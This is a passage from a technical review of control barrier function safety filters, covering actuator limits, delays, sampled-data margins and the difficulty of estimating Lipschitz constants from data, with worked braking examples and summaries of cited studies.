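A learned model can also be affine by construction. Castañeda and colleagues do this for a Gaussian process through the choice of kernel. For one command, their kernel is

k((x, u), (x′, u′)) = k₁(x, x′) + u u′ k₂(x, x′).

The first part models the drift, and the second models the effect of each unit of command. Each prediction is then affine in the command u, and its variance is quadratic in u. If the filter subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation for caution, it has to solve a second-order cone programme, which is harder than a quadratic programme but still convex. The learned part also has to match the rest of the model. *Sample-efficient Safe Learning for Online Nonlinear Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) obtains a linear condition when both the known equations and the learned correction are affine in u. Some earlier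 methods made the correction depend only on the state. Zhou and colleagues criticise this because it assumes that the effect of each command is already known.

Castañeda and colleagues report that their kernel fits much better than arbitrary ones. The affine form lets a measurement at one command inform predictions at all the others, which helps only if the plant is affine. Suppose a team tests the curved brakes only gently, at commands of 0, 0.15 and 0.3. The best straight line through the results predicts 0.91 m/s² at full braking, but the true value is 0.7. With the kernel's settings fixed, a Gaussian process's error bars depend on where the measurements lie, not on how well the predictions fit them, so more gentle tests would narrow the error bar at full braking around the wrong value. A general-purpose kernel would usually leave that error bar wide because there are no measurements nearby.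 The theorem behind the error bars does not cover this case, since it assumes that the true function has the kernel's affine form.

Zhou and colleagues compared the two kinds of model. Both models approximate a Gaussian process with sums of sines and cosines, but only one is affine in u. With the same safety filter, the affine model needed 0.38 milliseconds per solution on the cartpole and 0.44 on a simulated quadrotor, compared with 2.51 and 3.27 for the unstructured model. Part of the gap may come from the different solvers used for the convex and non-convex problems. In separate tests without the filter, the affine model also led to better task performance. Both simulated plants were affine in u, so the affine model's structural assumption was correct for them.

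Even so, the affine form alone was not enough for safety. When the affine model was used with a filter that ignored model error, 19% of cartpole runs and none of the quadrotor runs stayed safe. When Zhou and colleagues added a margin based on recent prediction errors, 100% of cartpole runs and 98% of quadrotor runs stayed safe. They do not report safety figures for the unstructured model with the same filter.

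A certificate that drops the affine premise still assumes that the model is accurate. *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2021) finds safe commands for an unstructured neural model but tests them on that same model, and warns that they may be unsafe on the actual plant. A fairer comparison would test an affine and an unstructured learned model with the same filter on a non-affine plant. Vamsi and colleagues used such a plant but did not test a learned affine model on it. Zhou and colleagues tested both kinds of model, but only on affine plants.

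## What if the actuators are weaker or slower than assumed?

Brakes with a perfectly linear response can still be too weak or too slow. Under the known-actuation premise, they are neither. This premise combines five claims about the hardware.

The input limits are the set U in the barrier condition. The gain g(x) is the effect of each unit of command. It has a sign as well as a size, since a motor wired backwards pushes at full strength in the wrong direction. Lag is a gradual response. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) models a missile whose fins turn at most 90° per second, so they need at least two-thirds of a second to swing from one stop at −30° to the other at 30°. Delay is the time before the actuator starts to respond. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic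 Environment* (Molnar, Kiss and colleagues, 2021) gives a delay of 0.5 to 1 second for a passenger car's powertrain. The fifth claim is that the controller reacts continuously, but a digital controller measures the state at intervals and holds each command until the next measurement.

### Crashes from the edge of the safe set

When the vehicle is 2 metres from the wall and closing at 2 m/s, it is exactly on the edge of the safe set, where h = 0. If a filter with a very steep α has let it coast this far and now commands full braking, the vehicle in the model stops just as it touches the wall.

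| What the brakes really do | Distance needed at 2 m/s (m) | Impact speed from 2 m (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver 1 m/s² at once | 2.0 | 0 |
| Deliver only 0.8 m/s² | 2.5 | 0.89 |
| Deliver 1 m/s² after a 0.1 s delay | 2.2 | 0.63 |
| Build up to 1 m/s² with a 0.1 s time constant | 2.2 | 0.62 |
| Deliver 0.8 m/s² after a 0.1 s delay | 2.7 | 1.06 |

With weak brakes, the squared impact speed is 4 − 2 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.8. With the delay, the vehicle travels 0.2 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 1.8 metres for braking and gives a squared impact speed of 4 − 2 × 1.8 = 0.4.

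The safety proof requires that h not fall at the edge. The rate of change of h is v(b − 1), where b is the braking the vehicle actually gets. With b = 0.8, h falls at 0.4 m/s even when the filter commands full braking. During the delay, b is zero and h falls at 2 m/s.

Two different faults could produce the second row. If the brakes saturate at 0.8 m/s², a command of 0.5 still gives 0.5. If every command loses a fifth of its effect, a command of 0.5 gives 0.4. The safe set is the same in both cases, but gentle braking reveals only the loss of gain, not the saturation.

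Holding commands between measurements can also cause a crash, even with perfect brakes. Suppose a filter with α(h) = 20h updates every 0.1 seconds. At 2.05 metres and 2 m/s, h is 0.05, and the filter allows a braking command of 1 − 20 × 0.05/2 = 0.5. A continuous filter would require harder braking within milliseconds, but this one holds 0.5 for the full interval. By then the vehicle is 1.85 metres away at 1.95 m/s, which is outside the safe set, and full braking from there ends in an impact at 0.31 m/s. With α(h) = h, the filter would have required 0.975 at the same starting point and kept h positive.

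### A theorem that assumes its own conclusion

Kim's critique, published in March 2026 and later revised, concerns guarantees made without checking the actuators. It opens with a deliberately empty theorem, which states that if some controller keeps a system inside a set forever, then the set is forward invariant under that controller. The proof takes one line because the conclusion repeats the assumption.

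Kim argues that many CBF papers have this structure. The standard theorem is correct and useful, since it turns an inequality at each state into a claim about the whole future. But it applies only if h is a CBF. An author who assumes this, and then concludes that the filter is safe, has assumed the part that is hard to prove. Capone and colleagues' theorem makes this type of assumption when it requires that some allowed command always meets the condition with a margin.

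A candidate CBF is therefore not necessarily a valid one. Kim calls any differentiable h a candidate if its non-negative set contains only states where no accident has yet happened. Designers often take one from geometry, such as the distance to an obstacle. The candidate becomes valid when someone shows that at every state in that set, at least one command within the true limits satisfies the inequality. Where no such command exists, the filter's optimisation problem has no solution and the theorem does not apply. Validity depends on both h and the actuators. For example, p − v²/2 is a valid CBF for brakes that deliver 1 m/s², but not for brakes that deliver 0.8 m/s².

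Kim points out that a real solver can also violate the theorem's requirement that commands be Lipschitz continuous when it switches between constraints or stops at a numerical tolerance.

The plant's dynamics and input limits are physical facts, but the designer chooses the rest of the barrier condition: h, α and the region where the safety claim applies. In the wall example, these choices can make even the simple candidate h = p work. The command affects distance only through speed, so the designer applies the barrier condition twice, with the same constant a each time, which gives a high-order CBF. The first application requires v ≤ ap, and the second requires braking of at least 2av − a²p. On the boundary v = ap, the required braking is av. With a = 1 and a speed of 2 m/s, that is 2 m/s², twice what the brakes can deliver. Lowering a to 0.5 reduces this to 1 m/s², but the vehicle must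 then be 4 metres from the wall at that speed instead of 2. Alternatively, the designer can keep a = 1 and claim safety only for speeds up to 1 m/s.

Kim also rejects some common substitutes for this check. A system that has succeeded in a million trials can fail in the next one if nobody has proved invariance. Penalising unsafe behaviour during training produces what Kim calls a "safety-informed" controller, but it can still issue unsafe commands. Writing safety as a hard constraint helps only if the optimisation problem stays solvable at every future step.

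### Robots that are safe when left alone

Many published demonstrations would not reveal an invalid candidate. Kim calls a system passively safe if it stays in the safe set when the command is zero. The simplest example is the single integrator, a point whose command is its velocity. It stops immediately when the command is zero, so it can always avoid a stationary obstacle. A double integrator, such as the vehicle approaching the wall, keeps moving when the command is zero because its command is its acceleration.

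Kim objects to a pattern in which researchers state a theorem about control-affine plants in general, choose distance from an obstacle as h, build a filter and declare the system safe, then run the experiment on a robot modelled as a single integrator. Robot arms are often modelled this way because a fast inner controller tracks the commanded joint velocities. The safety claim still rests on an assumption about the actuators, because the inner controller must deliver those velocities and a heavy arm moving fast cannot stop at once. Wilkinson and colleagues' arm filter depended on such tracking.

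Kim ran 100 randomised trials per setting in a 10-by-10-metre simulated workspace with ten round obstacles. One filter used the CBF condition, and the other used a naive constraint that only required the robot to be clear of obstacles one 0.01-second step ahead, or two steps ahead for the double integrator.

On the single integrator and on a three-jointed arm commanded by joint velocity, neither filter allowed any collisions at any setting. On the double integrator, the naive constraint led to collisions in 87% to 93% of trials, depending on the speed limit, because it took effect too late for the robot to stop. The robot could brake at 5 m/s², so it needed 0.1 metres to stop from 1 m/s, but in two steps it covered only 0.02 metres.

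The high-order CBF filter's performance depended on its gain, the constant a from the wall example. The table gives the percentage of double-integrator trials that ended in a collision.

| Gain | 1 m/s limit | 2 m/s | 3 m/s | 4 m/s | 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 31 | 33 | 32 | 30 |
| 4 | 17 | 68 | 68 | 63 | 60 |
| 5 | 50 | 80 | 82 | 77 | 74 |

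A higher gain lets the robot approach faster and brake later, which requires harder braking than the actuators can deliver. The optimisation problem became unsolvable in at most 8% of trials at any setting, so an engineer who watched only for solver failures would have missed most of the dangerous cases.

A collision shows that the certificate was invalid under the tested conditions. As Kim acknowledges, the low gains could still be invalid even though they produced no collisions. With no collisions in 100 trials at a setting, the true collision rate there could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

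### What the crowd-navigation study certifies

The revised version of the critique adds a study of learned controllers. Kim used reinforcement learning to train two neural-network controllers to cross a crowd of 10 to 20 moving obstacles. The reward for the second controller also penalised violations of the barrier condition. Kim tested each controller with and without a CBF filter, over 500 new episodes for each crowd size. The results with 20 obstacles were as follows.

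| Controller | Collisions (%) | Successes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 19.4 | 80.6 |
| CBF reward | 15.6 | 84.4 |
| Ordinary reward, with filter | 10.8 | 89.2 |
| CBF reward, with filter | 9.8 | 90.2 |

The filter reduced collisions more than the reward did. If the episodes are independent, the filter's reduction from 19.4% to 10.8% is nearly four standard errors, while the reduction from the reward alone is about 1.6. The two filtered controllers differ by only five collisions in 500 episodes, which could easily be chance.

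None of the four controllers has a certificate. The reward changed what the network tended to do but did not rule out any unsafe command. The filter did rule out commands, but about one episode in ten still ended in a collision, even though the robot was a single integrator. The robot is not passively safe around moving obstacles, because they can hit it while it stands still. Kim suggests that the remaining collisions happen because avoiding several obstacles at once can require commands that conflict or exceed the speed limit, and because the filter updates only every 0.1 seconds.

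### Fitting the safe set to the input limits

If a candidate safe set fails under the true actuator limits, the designer can look for a smaller set inside it. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2021) illustrates the problem with a plant that obeys dx/dt = x + u, where u lies between −1 and 1 and x must not exceed 2. At x = 2, even the strongest corrective command leaves x rising at 1 unit per second. The controller can stop x from rising only if x is at most 1, so a plant that starts between 1 and 2 is within the safety limit but will eventually exceed it under any allowed commands.

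Their method trims such states away. It starts from the candidate h and defines

b₁(x) = inf over u in U of [L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u + α₀(h(x))],

where "inf" (the infimum) is the smallest value over the permitted commands. Where b₁ is non-negative, even the worst permitted command cannot make h fall faster than α₀(h), so no path can leave the original set through such a state. The controller now has to keep b₁ non-negative instead. If that is impossible too, the designer repeats the step to get b₂, and so on. The final function is an input-constrained CBF if some permitted command satisfies its barrier condition throughout the intersection of all the sets.

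For the wall, the candidate h = p gives b₁ = α₀(p) − v. Choosing α₀(p) = √(2p) makes b₁ ≥ 0 equivalent to p ≥ v²/2, which is the safe set from the start of the report.

Agrawal and Panagou test the method on simulated cruise control with braking limited to a quarter of gravity. An ordinary CBF filter, designed without that limit, starts to brake at 5.0 seconds, reaches the limit at 5.9 seconds and leaves the safe set. Their filter starts to brake at 2.9 seconds and stays in the set. To check that their barrier function is valid, they search for the state where the barrier condition holds by the smallest margin, and find a margin of 2.33. The problem is non-convex, so a standard solver may miss a worse state, which makes the check weaker than a proof.

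The repair assumes that U is correct and that f and g are known exactly. If the brakes deliver only 0.8 m/s², the right choice is α₀(p) = √(1.6p), but nothing in the construction reveals that U is wrong. The paper leaves model errors to future work.

### Uncertain gain

A filter may be especially sensitive to gain errors while it is intervening. Autenrieb and colleagues demonstrate this with a small example in which speed, x₂, must stay between −30 and 30:

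dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = 25x₁ + 2x₂ + 20u.

The original controller has a gain margin of 8.14 decibels, so the loop stays stable even if the gain is wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Its phase margin, which measures tolerance of lag and delay, is 47.2°. When the filter is active, both margins fall to zero.

At the limit x₂ = 30, an active filter leaves no margin because it chooses u so that 20u exactly cancels 25x₁ + 60. If the actuator delivers only 80% of the command, a fifth of 25x₁ + 60 remains, and x₂ rises past its limit whenever x₁ is above −2.4.

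Autenrieb and colleagues therefore leave the existing controller unchanged and apply the filter to the reference signal, the target that the controller follows. The filter still adds its own feedback path, but they derive a limit on how sharply it may react if the linearised loop is to keep a chosen rate of decay. However, the barrier condition now depends on a model of the whole closed loop, including the airframe and its controller.

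Another approach is to learn the gain during operation. In *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026) treat the unknown parts of both f and g as fixed coefficients multiplying known terms. An estimator updates its estimate of each coefficient and bounds the error. Like Safari and Hoagg's filter, theirs checks a predicted path to a backup set. It computes this path from the estimates, assuming the backup controller is in charge throughout, and adds a margin for estimation error.

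In the wall example, suppose the team knows only that the brakes deliver between 0.7 and 1.1 m/s² at full command. The team must plan for 0.7, at which the vehicle needs 2.86 metres to stop from 2 m/s. If measurements narrow the range to between 0.78 and 0.82, the team can plan for 0.78, and the stopping distance falls to 2.56 metres. The reduction is smaller for long predictions, because the error allowance can grow exponentially with the prediction time. With a Lipschitz constant of 1 per second and a steady source of error, extending the prediction from two seconds to four makes the allowance more than eight times as large.

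The method requires known upper and lower limits for every coefficient and a backup controller that works for all values between them. In effect, it also requires knowing the sign of the gain. If the range for the brake gain included zero, no approaching vehicle would count as safe, because the brakes might do nothing.

Daş and colleagues treat the coefficients as fixed, which is a serious restriction for actuator faults. In their example estimator, the error bound can shrink but never widen. Suppose the brakes deliver 1 m/s² when the drive begins, the range narrows around that value, and the brakes then overheat and drop to 0.8 m/s². The true value now lies outside the range, and the certificate no longer covers the vehicle. Detecting such a change requires a runtime monitor. The estimator's equations also omit measurement noise, which would keep the bound from shrinking so neatly.

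### Margins between samples

For a digital controller, satisfying the barrier condition at each measurement is not enough. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, add a margin to the inequality to cover whatever can happen before the next one. In an earlier method, the margin came from Lipschitz constants and the plant's top speed of change. One of their replacements uses the second derivative of h instead, and they prove that its margin is at most half as large as that of a Lipschitz-based version they had already tightened. With the sign convention of the wall example, it requires

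dh/dt ≥ −(γ/T)h + Tη/2

at each measurement. T is the time between measurements, γ is a constant between 0 and 1, and η bounds how strongly the rate of change of h can itself decrease in that time.

While the vehicle is closing on the wall, η is 2 m/s², the value for a full-acceleration command. With T = 0.1 seconds and γ = 1, full braking satisfies the inequality only if h is at least 0.01 metres. Sampling therefore reduces the vehicle's usable space by one centimetre, much less than the half-metre lost to weak brakes at 2 m/s. But the engineer computes η from the model, over all the states the vehicle could reach in one interval. If the actuators respond differently from the model, η may be too small.

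Some results tolerate the error instead of adding a margin. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that if the error from holding commands is small enough, the system stays in a slightly larger set. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) gives a similar result for errors in the delivered command, and notes that the applied command may then lie outside the permitted set. In the wall example, a guarantee that h stays above −0.1 allows an impact at 0.45 m/s. This guarantee protects the vehicle only if the designer has modelled the wall as at least 0.1 metres closer than it is.

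### Predicting across a delay

If the delay is known, the controller can choose each command for the state in which it will take effect. In *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020) store the commands that have not yet acted and run the model forward through them. The filter applies the barrier condition to the predicted state. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the vehicle at 2 m/s starts full braking at 2.2 metres instead of 2, and stops in time.

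In simulation, an ordinary filter kept a Segway within the required half metre of its starting point with 40 updates per second but failed with 20. It also failed with a delay of 30 milliseconds. A filter with margins for sampling and estimation error kept the Segway safe.

The theorem for delays requires an accurate model, a known delay that is a whole number of update intervals, and a starting state from which the vehicle stays safe until the first command arrives. If the braking delay is 0.2 seconds but the filter assumes 0.1, the vehicle hits the wall at 0.63 m/s, the same speed as when the filter ignored a delay of 0.1 seconds. An extension of the theorem allows for a bounded prediction error, but someone has to supply the bound.

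Other road users make prediction harder. Molnar and colleagues simulated a car with a one-second delay following a human driver. A filter that ignored the delay failed even when the leader kept a constant speed. A filter that predicted the follower's motion and assumed the leader would hold its speed worked until the leader braked. The researchers then assumed that the leader never accelerates or brakes at more than 2.5 m/s², which limits the prediction error over one second to 2.5 m/s in the leader's speed and 1.25 metres in its position. With margins for both errors, the follower stayed safe when the leader braked at 2 m/s², which is within the assumed limit. The filter no longer assumes that its own car responds without delay, but it now relies on a limit on the other driver's braking, and an emergency stop can be far harder than 2.5 m/s².

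### Bounding actuator dynamics that nobody has modelled

When neither the delay nor the lag is known exactly, engineers can bound their combined effect. *Control Barrier Functions With Unmodeled Dynamics Using Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Seiler, Jankovic and Hellstrom, 2021) models the command that reaches the plant as u + w, where u is the command sent and w is the deviation from it. For a delay τ, w is u(t − τ) − u(t). Because w depends on past commands, treating it as an independent disturbance would be wrong.

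An integral quadratic constraint limits the accumulated size of w rather than its value at any instant. The designer passes the command u through a chosen filter F to get a signal z, and assumes that

∫₀ᵀ e^{αt}(z² − w²) dt ≥ 0 for every T,

where α is a positive constant. In other words, the weighted energy of the deviation never exceeds that of z. The safety filter then requires dh/dt to be at least −αh + λ(z² − w²) for every possible w, where λ is a positive constant. Integrating this inequality over time and applying the energy bound shows that h never falls below zero if it starts at zero or above.

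In the example, a point mass must pass an obstacle with a radius of 1.5 metres. An unmodelled delay of 0.13 seconds makes the ordinary filter's commands oscillate, and the mass slightly enters the forbidden region. With the robust filter, the mass takes a wider path with less oscillation and stays outside the region.

The new premise is that the real actuator belongs to the set F describes. Seiler and colleagues built F to cover delays up to 0.13 seconds by fitting it above the frequency responses of ten sample delays. The bound is therefore plausible but unproven for the delays in between, and an actuator with a longer delay may fall outside the set. Seiler and colleagues also warn that the filter's optimisation problem may have no solution, even when the commands have no limits. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that a suitable command always exists, the kind of assumption Kim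 wants authors to verify.

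## Can a Lipschitz bound on an unknown system be learned from samples?

Seiler and colleagues fitted their actuator bound to ten sample delays and had no proof for the delays in between. Certificates built on measurements of a plant similarly lack proof for the states between samples. Engineers usually close this gap with a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the plant's behaviour can change from one state to the next. If the bound is correct, finitely many measurements can prove a claim about every state. Measurements cannot establish that a proposed bound is high enough, although they can reveal that it is too low.

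### From finitely many checks to every state

Suppose a certificate requires some quantity q(x), such as the slack in the barrier condition, to be zero or more at every state. A team checks q at a set of sample points and finds at least 0.1 each time. Every state lies within 0.01 of a sample point, and the Lipschitz constant L of q is at most 10. Moving from a sample point to any state near it can lower q by at most 10 × 0.01, so

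q(x) ≥ 0.1 − 10 × 0.01 = 0

at every state. This is called a covering argument, because the neighbourhoods of the sample points together cover the whole set.

The number of samples needed grows quickly with the number of state variables. If each variable runs from 0 to 1, 50 evenly spaced values put every value within 0.01 of one of them. Two variables need 50² = 2,500 points, and six need 50⁶, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁰, which would take about 500 years to collect at one measurement a second. This count measures the distance between two points as the largest difference in any single variable. If the straight-line distance must be within 0.01 instead, a grid in six dimensions needs more than 3 × 10¹² points.

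Mulagaleti and Del Prete use fewer samples by spacing them farther apart deep inside the safe set, where a state can move farther without leaving it.

Now suppose that the true L is 20, not 10. In one dimension, q could be

q(x) = 0.1 − 20 × (distance from x to the nearest sample point).

This function equals 0.1 at every sample point, so it passes every check. Halfway between two sample points it equals 0.1 − 20 × 0.01 = −0.1, which violates the condition. The condition fails at half of all states. In the six-dimensional version it fails at 98% of them, because only 1/64 of each grid cell is close enough to the sample point at its centre to satisfy the condition. The violation can't be detected from the data, because all the readings are identical and the steepest slope between any two of them is zero.

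A second grid, shifted by half the grid spacing, would expose this function, but the same construction works for any finite set of sample points, including random ones. A real plant is less likely to have a regular pattern of dips than a single narrow one, for instance at one speed where the brakes judder. A few thousand samples could easily miss that dip.

### Checking a network exactly

A neural network can also be steep between samples, but its weights are known, so we can bound its Lipschitz constant without sampling. The simplest bound is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. If one layer stretches differences by at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the constant for the two together is at most 6. Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. The output of such a network is made of finitely many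 linear pieces, so its exact constant is the slope of the steepest piece.

Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, use this patchwork to check a barrier function without any sampling error. On each piece, h has a fixed gradient w. They prove that the safe set is forward invariant if and only if

w · f(x) ≥ 0

at every point x on the edge of the set, for each piece that the edge passes through. Here f(x) is the velocity of the closed loop, so the inequality means that no motion at the edge points outwards.

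The algorithm takes one safe point and one unsafe point and repeatedly halves the line between them until it finds a piece containing part of the edge. It then follows the edge from piece to neighbouring piece, which reaches every piece containing part of the edge if the edge is connected. For each piece, a solver either proves the inequality or looks for a state that violates it. In tests, the method verified 17 of 24 candidate networks and disproved the other seven. Running time rises steeply with dimension. One six-variable candidate with 24 hidden neurons took about 8,000 times as long as a two-variable candidate with 32.

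The check requires both the network and the equations f. If f is a model fitted to data, someone must still bound its error at every edge point, including those without measurements.

### Slopes in the data

The obvious estimate of a plant's Lipschitz constant is the largest slope in the data:

L̂ = max over i ≠ j of |y_i − y_j| / |x_i − x_j|,

where y_i is the measured response at state x_i. Without measurement noise, L̂ can never exceed the true constant L, because L is at least as large as every slope. In the earlier braking tests, the deceleration was 1 m/s² at both 1 m/s and 2 m/s, so L̂ is zero. Taken literally, that would mean a deceleration of exactly 1 m/s² at 1.5 m/s. If L were really 0.5, the deceleration there could be as low as 0.75 m/s².

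Keslin (2026) points out in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* that the Lipschitz constant L is a supremum over all inputs, so no formula can estimate an upper bound from data alone while some inputs remain unsampled. This is always the case for a plant with continuous states. The available estimators therefore either approach L from below or add assumptions.

| Estimator | Guarantee | Finite data or asymptotic? | Further assumptions |
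|---|---|---|---|
| Largest observed slope | Never above L | Finite | No noise |
| Noise-corrected confidence bound | Not above L with a chosen probability; converges to L | Finite for the probability, asymptotic for the convergence | Normal noise of limited variance; repeated readings |
| Extreme-value fit | None for the fitted number | Rests on an asymptotic theorem | The largest slopes follow a reverse Weibull distribution |
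| Kernel density of slopes | None that it exceeds L | – | Smooth function; samples surround its steepest point |
| Kernel estimate of a transition density | Average error shrinks at a known rate | Asymptotic | Known bounds on the density and its third derivatives |

Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, calculate how quickly the largest slope approaches L. For n random samples in d dimensions, and any sufficiently small δ, it reaches at least

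(1 − δ)L − Cδ

with a probability of at least 1 − 3exp(−nκδ^(2d−1)). Halving δ at the same confidence takes 2^(2d−1) times as many samples, which is twice as many in one dimension and 2,048 times as many in six. The constants C and κ also matter. C depends on how sharply the function curves, which the data do not reveal, so a team cannot work out how close its own estimate is.

The result requires a twice-differentiable function and samples that surround the point where the function is steepest. The paper's example is 1.5 sin q, whose slope reaches 1.5 at q = 0. If all the samples come from q between 1 and 2, no slope in the data exceeds 0.81, however many there are.

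Yang, Zheng and Li (2024), in *On the Stability of Datatic Control Systems*, use a local version of the largest slope to check stability directly from data. They acknowledge that recordings contain no information about the states between them unless someone assumes continuity of some kind. Around each data point, they find the constants L_x (for changes in state) and L_u (for changes in command) that minimise

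λL_x² + L_u²

while still satisfying

|ẋ_i − ẋ_j| ≤ L_x |x_i − x_j| + L_u |u_i − u_j|

for every neighbouring data point j. Here ẋ is the measured rate of change of the state and λ is a chosen weight. The constants limit what the plant could do under a command that nobody has tried. A solver then looks for the worst possibility within those limits, and the test passes if even that would reduce the Lyapunov function.

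Yang and his two co-authors chose local constants because global ones allowed so much variation that the test often failed. This choice makes the test easier to pass, because smaller constants are easier to satisfy and the method picks the smallest that the data permit. The researchers also concede that their test is not rigorous, because it examines only the sampled states.

### Correcting for noise

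Noise removes even the guarantee that the largest slope is an underestimate. Suppose a vehicle's true deceleration does not depend on speed, and each reading has an error with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s². Two readings taken 0.01 m/s apart will typically differ by about 0.07 m/s², which gives a slope of 7 when the true slope is zero. If no error exceeds e, subtracting 2e from each difference restores the guarantee:

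L̂ = max over i ≠ j of (|y_i − y_j| − 2e) / |x_i − x_j|.

The limit e is then one more premise. Keslin avoids it by taking repeated readings at each input. The estimate is the smallest λ for which some function φ, with a Lipschitz constant of at most λ, fits the readings closely enough:

Σ √n_i |φ(x_i) − ȳ_i| / s_i ≤ D_α.

Here ȳ_i and s_i are the mean and standard deviation of the n_i readings at input x_i. The cutoff D_α is set so that the true function passes with probability 1 − α. When it passes, the estimate cannot exceed L. The estimate is therefore a lower confidence bound on L, despite the paper's title. Keslin proves that the estimate rises to L as the number of sampled inputs grows.

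Keslin also suggests that a large α makes an overestimate of L more likely and so bounds L from above "in some sense". But raising α only lowers the cutoff, which forces φ to follow the readings more closely, including their noise. A larger α adds no information about untested inputs, and the paper gives no probability that the resulting estimate exceeds L.

### Extrapolating beyond the largest slope

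Extreme-value methods estimate how large a quantity could become from the largest values seen so far, much as engineers estimate the height of a flood worse than any on record. Kazemi, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis*, apply the idea to slopes. They start the system from many pairs of nearby states, measure how far apart each pair ends up relative to its starting distance, and keep the largest ratio. After repeating this many times, they fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the set of maxima:

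G(s) = exp(−((a − s)/b)^c) for s < a, and G(s) = 1 for s ≥ a.

The parameters b and c set the distribution's scale and shape, and a is its upper limit. The fitted value of a is the estimate of L.

The method relies on a theorem about the maximum of many samples. If the distribution of that maximum approaches a limiting form, the form belongs to one of three families, and only the reverse Weibull family has an upper limit. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that the largest sampled slopes must follow this family, since slopes cannot exceed L. That does not follow, because the maxima of a bounded quantity can also approach the Gumbel family if values near the bound are rare enough. Even with the right family, the fitted upper limit a can fall on either side of L, and the algorithm returns it without a confidence interval.

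Rare steep regions are a more practical problem. If one pair in a million would land in such a region and a team draws 10,000 pairs, the chance that any of them lands there is about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, the fit is based only on the rest of the state space.

The estimate then becomes an input to a safety theorem. Kazemi and colleagues divide the state space into boxes and use sampled trajectories to bound where each box can lead. They add a margin γ proportional to the Lipschitz constant L. Under their theorem, the bounds are correct with confidence 1 − β, but β covers only the chance of an unrepresentative set of trajectories. If the estimate of L is half the true value, γ is half as large as the theorem requires and the stated confidence no longer follows. The researchers note that bounds built directly from the estimated L would have no formal guarantee, but they use the same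 estimate to set γ.

Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, use L in a similar way. They fit a barrier function to random samples and accept it only if

K* + L × r ≤ 0.

K* is negative when the conditions hold with a margin at the samples, and r is a radius that shrinks as samples accumulate. This is the covering argument with a confidence level in place of a complete grid. The number of samples needed grows with L to the power of the dimension, so doubling L in six dimensions multiplies that number by 64. Salamati and colleagues suggest an extreme-value fit as one way to estimate L.

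### Smoothing the slopes

Chakrabarty and colleagues have another way to go beyond the largest observed slope. They place a small bump K of width w on each of the N observed slopes ℓ_r and add the bumps together to estimate how slopes are distributed:

p(ℓ) = (1/(Nw)) Σ K((ℓ − ℓ_r)/w).

The estimate of L is the largest ℓ at which p(ℓ) is at least a small cutoff β. Because the bumps extend past the largest slope, the estimate can exceed L.

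The smoothed estimate exceeded the true Lipschitz constant L in every run on five test functions with known constants, using at least 100 data points and a β of 0.01 or less. For a function with a constant of 8.378, the estimate averaged 8.969 with 100 points and 8.507 with 500. However, all five functions have a single input, and matching the density of 100 points in one dimension would take 10¹² points in six. The convergence result limits how far the largest slope falls short of L, but it does not show that the smoothed estimate exceeds L.

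Underestimating the constant is the dangerous error for the controllers that Chakrabarty and colleagues design. A controller that is stable for every nonlinearity with a constant up to 9 is also stable if the true constant is 8, but it may be unstable if the true constant is 10. An older remedy, due to Strongin, multiplies the largest observed slope by a safety factor. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoid it because it can fail even for functions with a finite global constant. It would not help with the hidden dips either, because the largest observed slope there is zero and so is any multiple of it.

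### Upper bounds that need higher derivatives

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Unknown Stochastic Systems via Non-parametric Estimation*, obtain an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant for systems with random disturbances. For these systems, the constant measures how fast the probability density of the next state changes with the current state. They estimate that density by kernel smoothing, find its steepest slope and average the result over repeated runs. The error in the average shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(3+d)), where n is the number of samples and d is the dimension. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as much data in one dimension and 512 times as much in six.

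Adding the error to the estimate gives a bound on L, but calculating the error requires limits on the density's third derivatives. In a test on a linear system, Zhang and colleagues assume a limit of 0.2 and use 2,000 samples to get a bound of 0.0722. A team that does not know how steep a function is will rarely know its third derivatives, though Zhang and colleagues consider a rough limit on them reasonable to ask for. The bound is also asymptotic, so it omits terms that vanish only as the number of samples goes to infinity.

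The braking tests show the same exchange in a simpler form. If the second derivative of the braking response never exceeds M in size, and neighbouring tests are a distance s apart, then

L ≤ (largest slope between neighbouring tests) + Ms/2.

With tests at 1 and 2 m/s and M = 0.4, L is at most 0.2 between those speeds. This is a true upper bound from two noise-free measurements, but M is an assumption, as it was in the test for linearity.

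### Bounds from physics, simulation and design

Physical laws can supply a bound that covers states nobody has visited. A frictionless pendulum of length l has an angular acceleration of −(g/l) sin θ, which changes by at most g/l per radian. If the pendulum is at least 0.5 metres long, the Lipschitz constant is at most 19.6 at every angle. Measuring the length replaces sampling at many angles, because the law gives the acceleration at all of them. But a worn bearing or a snagging cable would add a term that the law leaves out, and that term could change sharply between nearby states.

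Salamati and colleagues give a formula for turning knowledge of this kind into the constant they need. For a barrier function of the form xᵀPx, and a plant that moves from x to f(x) plus noise at each step, they show that

L ≤ 2‖P‖(L₁RJ + L₂J + R).

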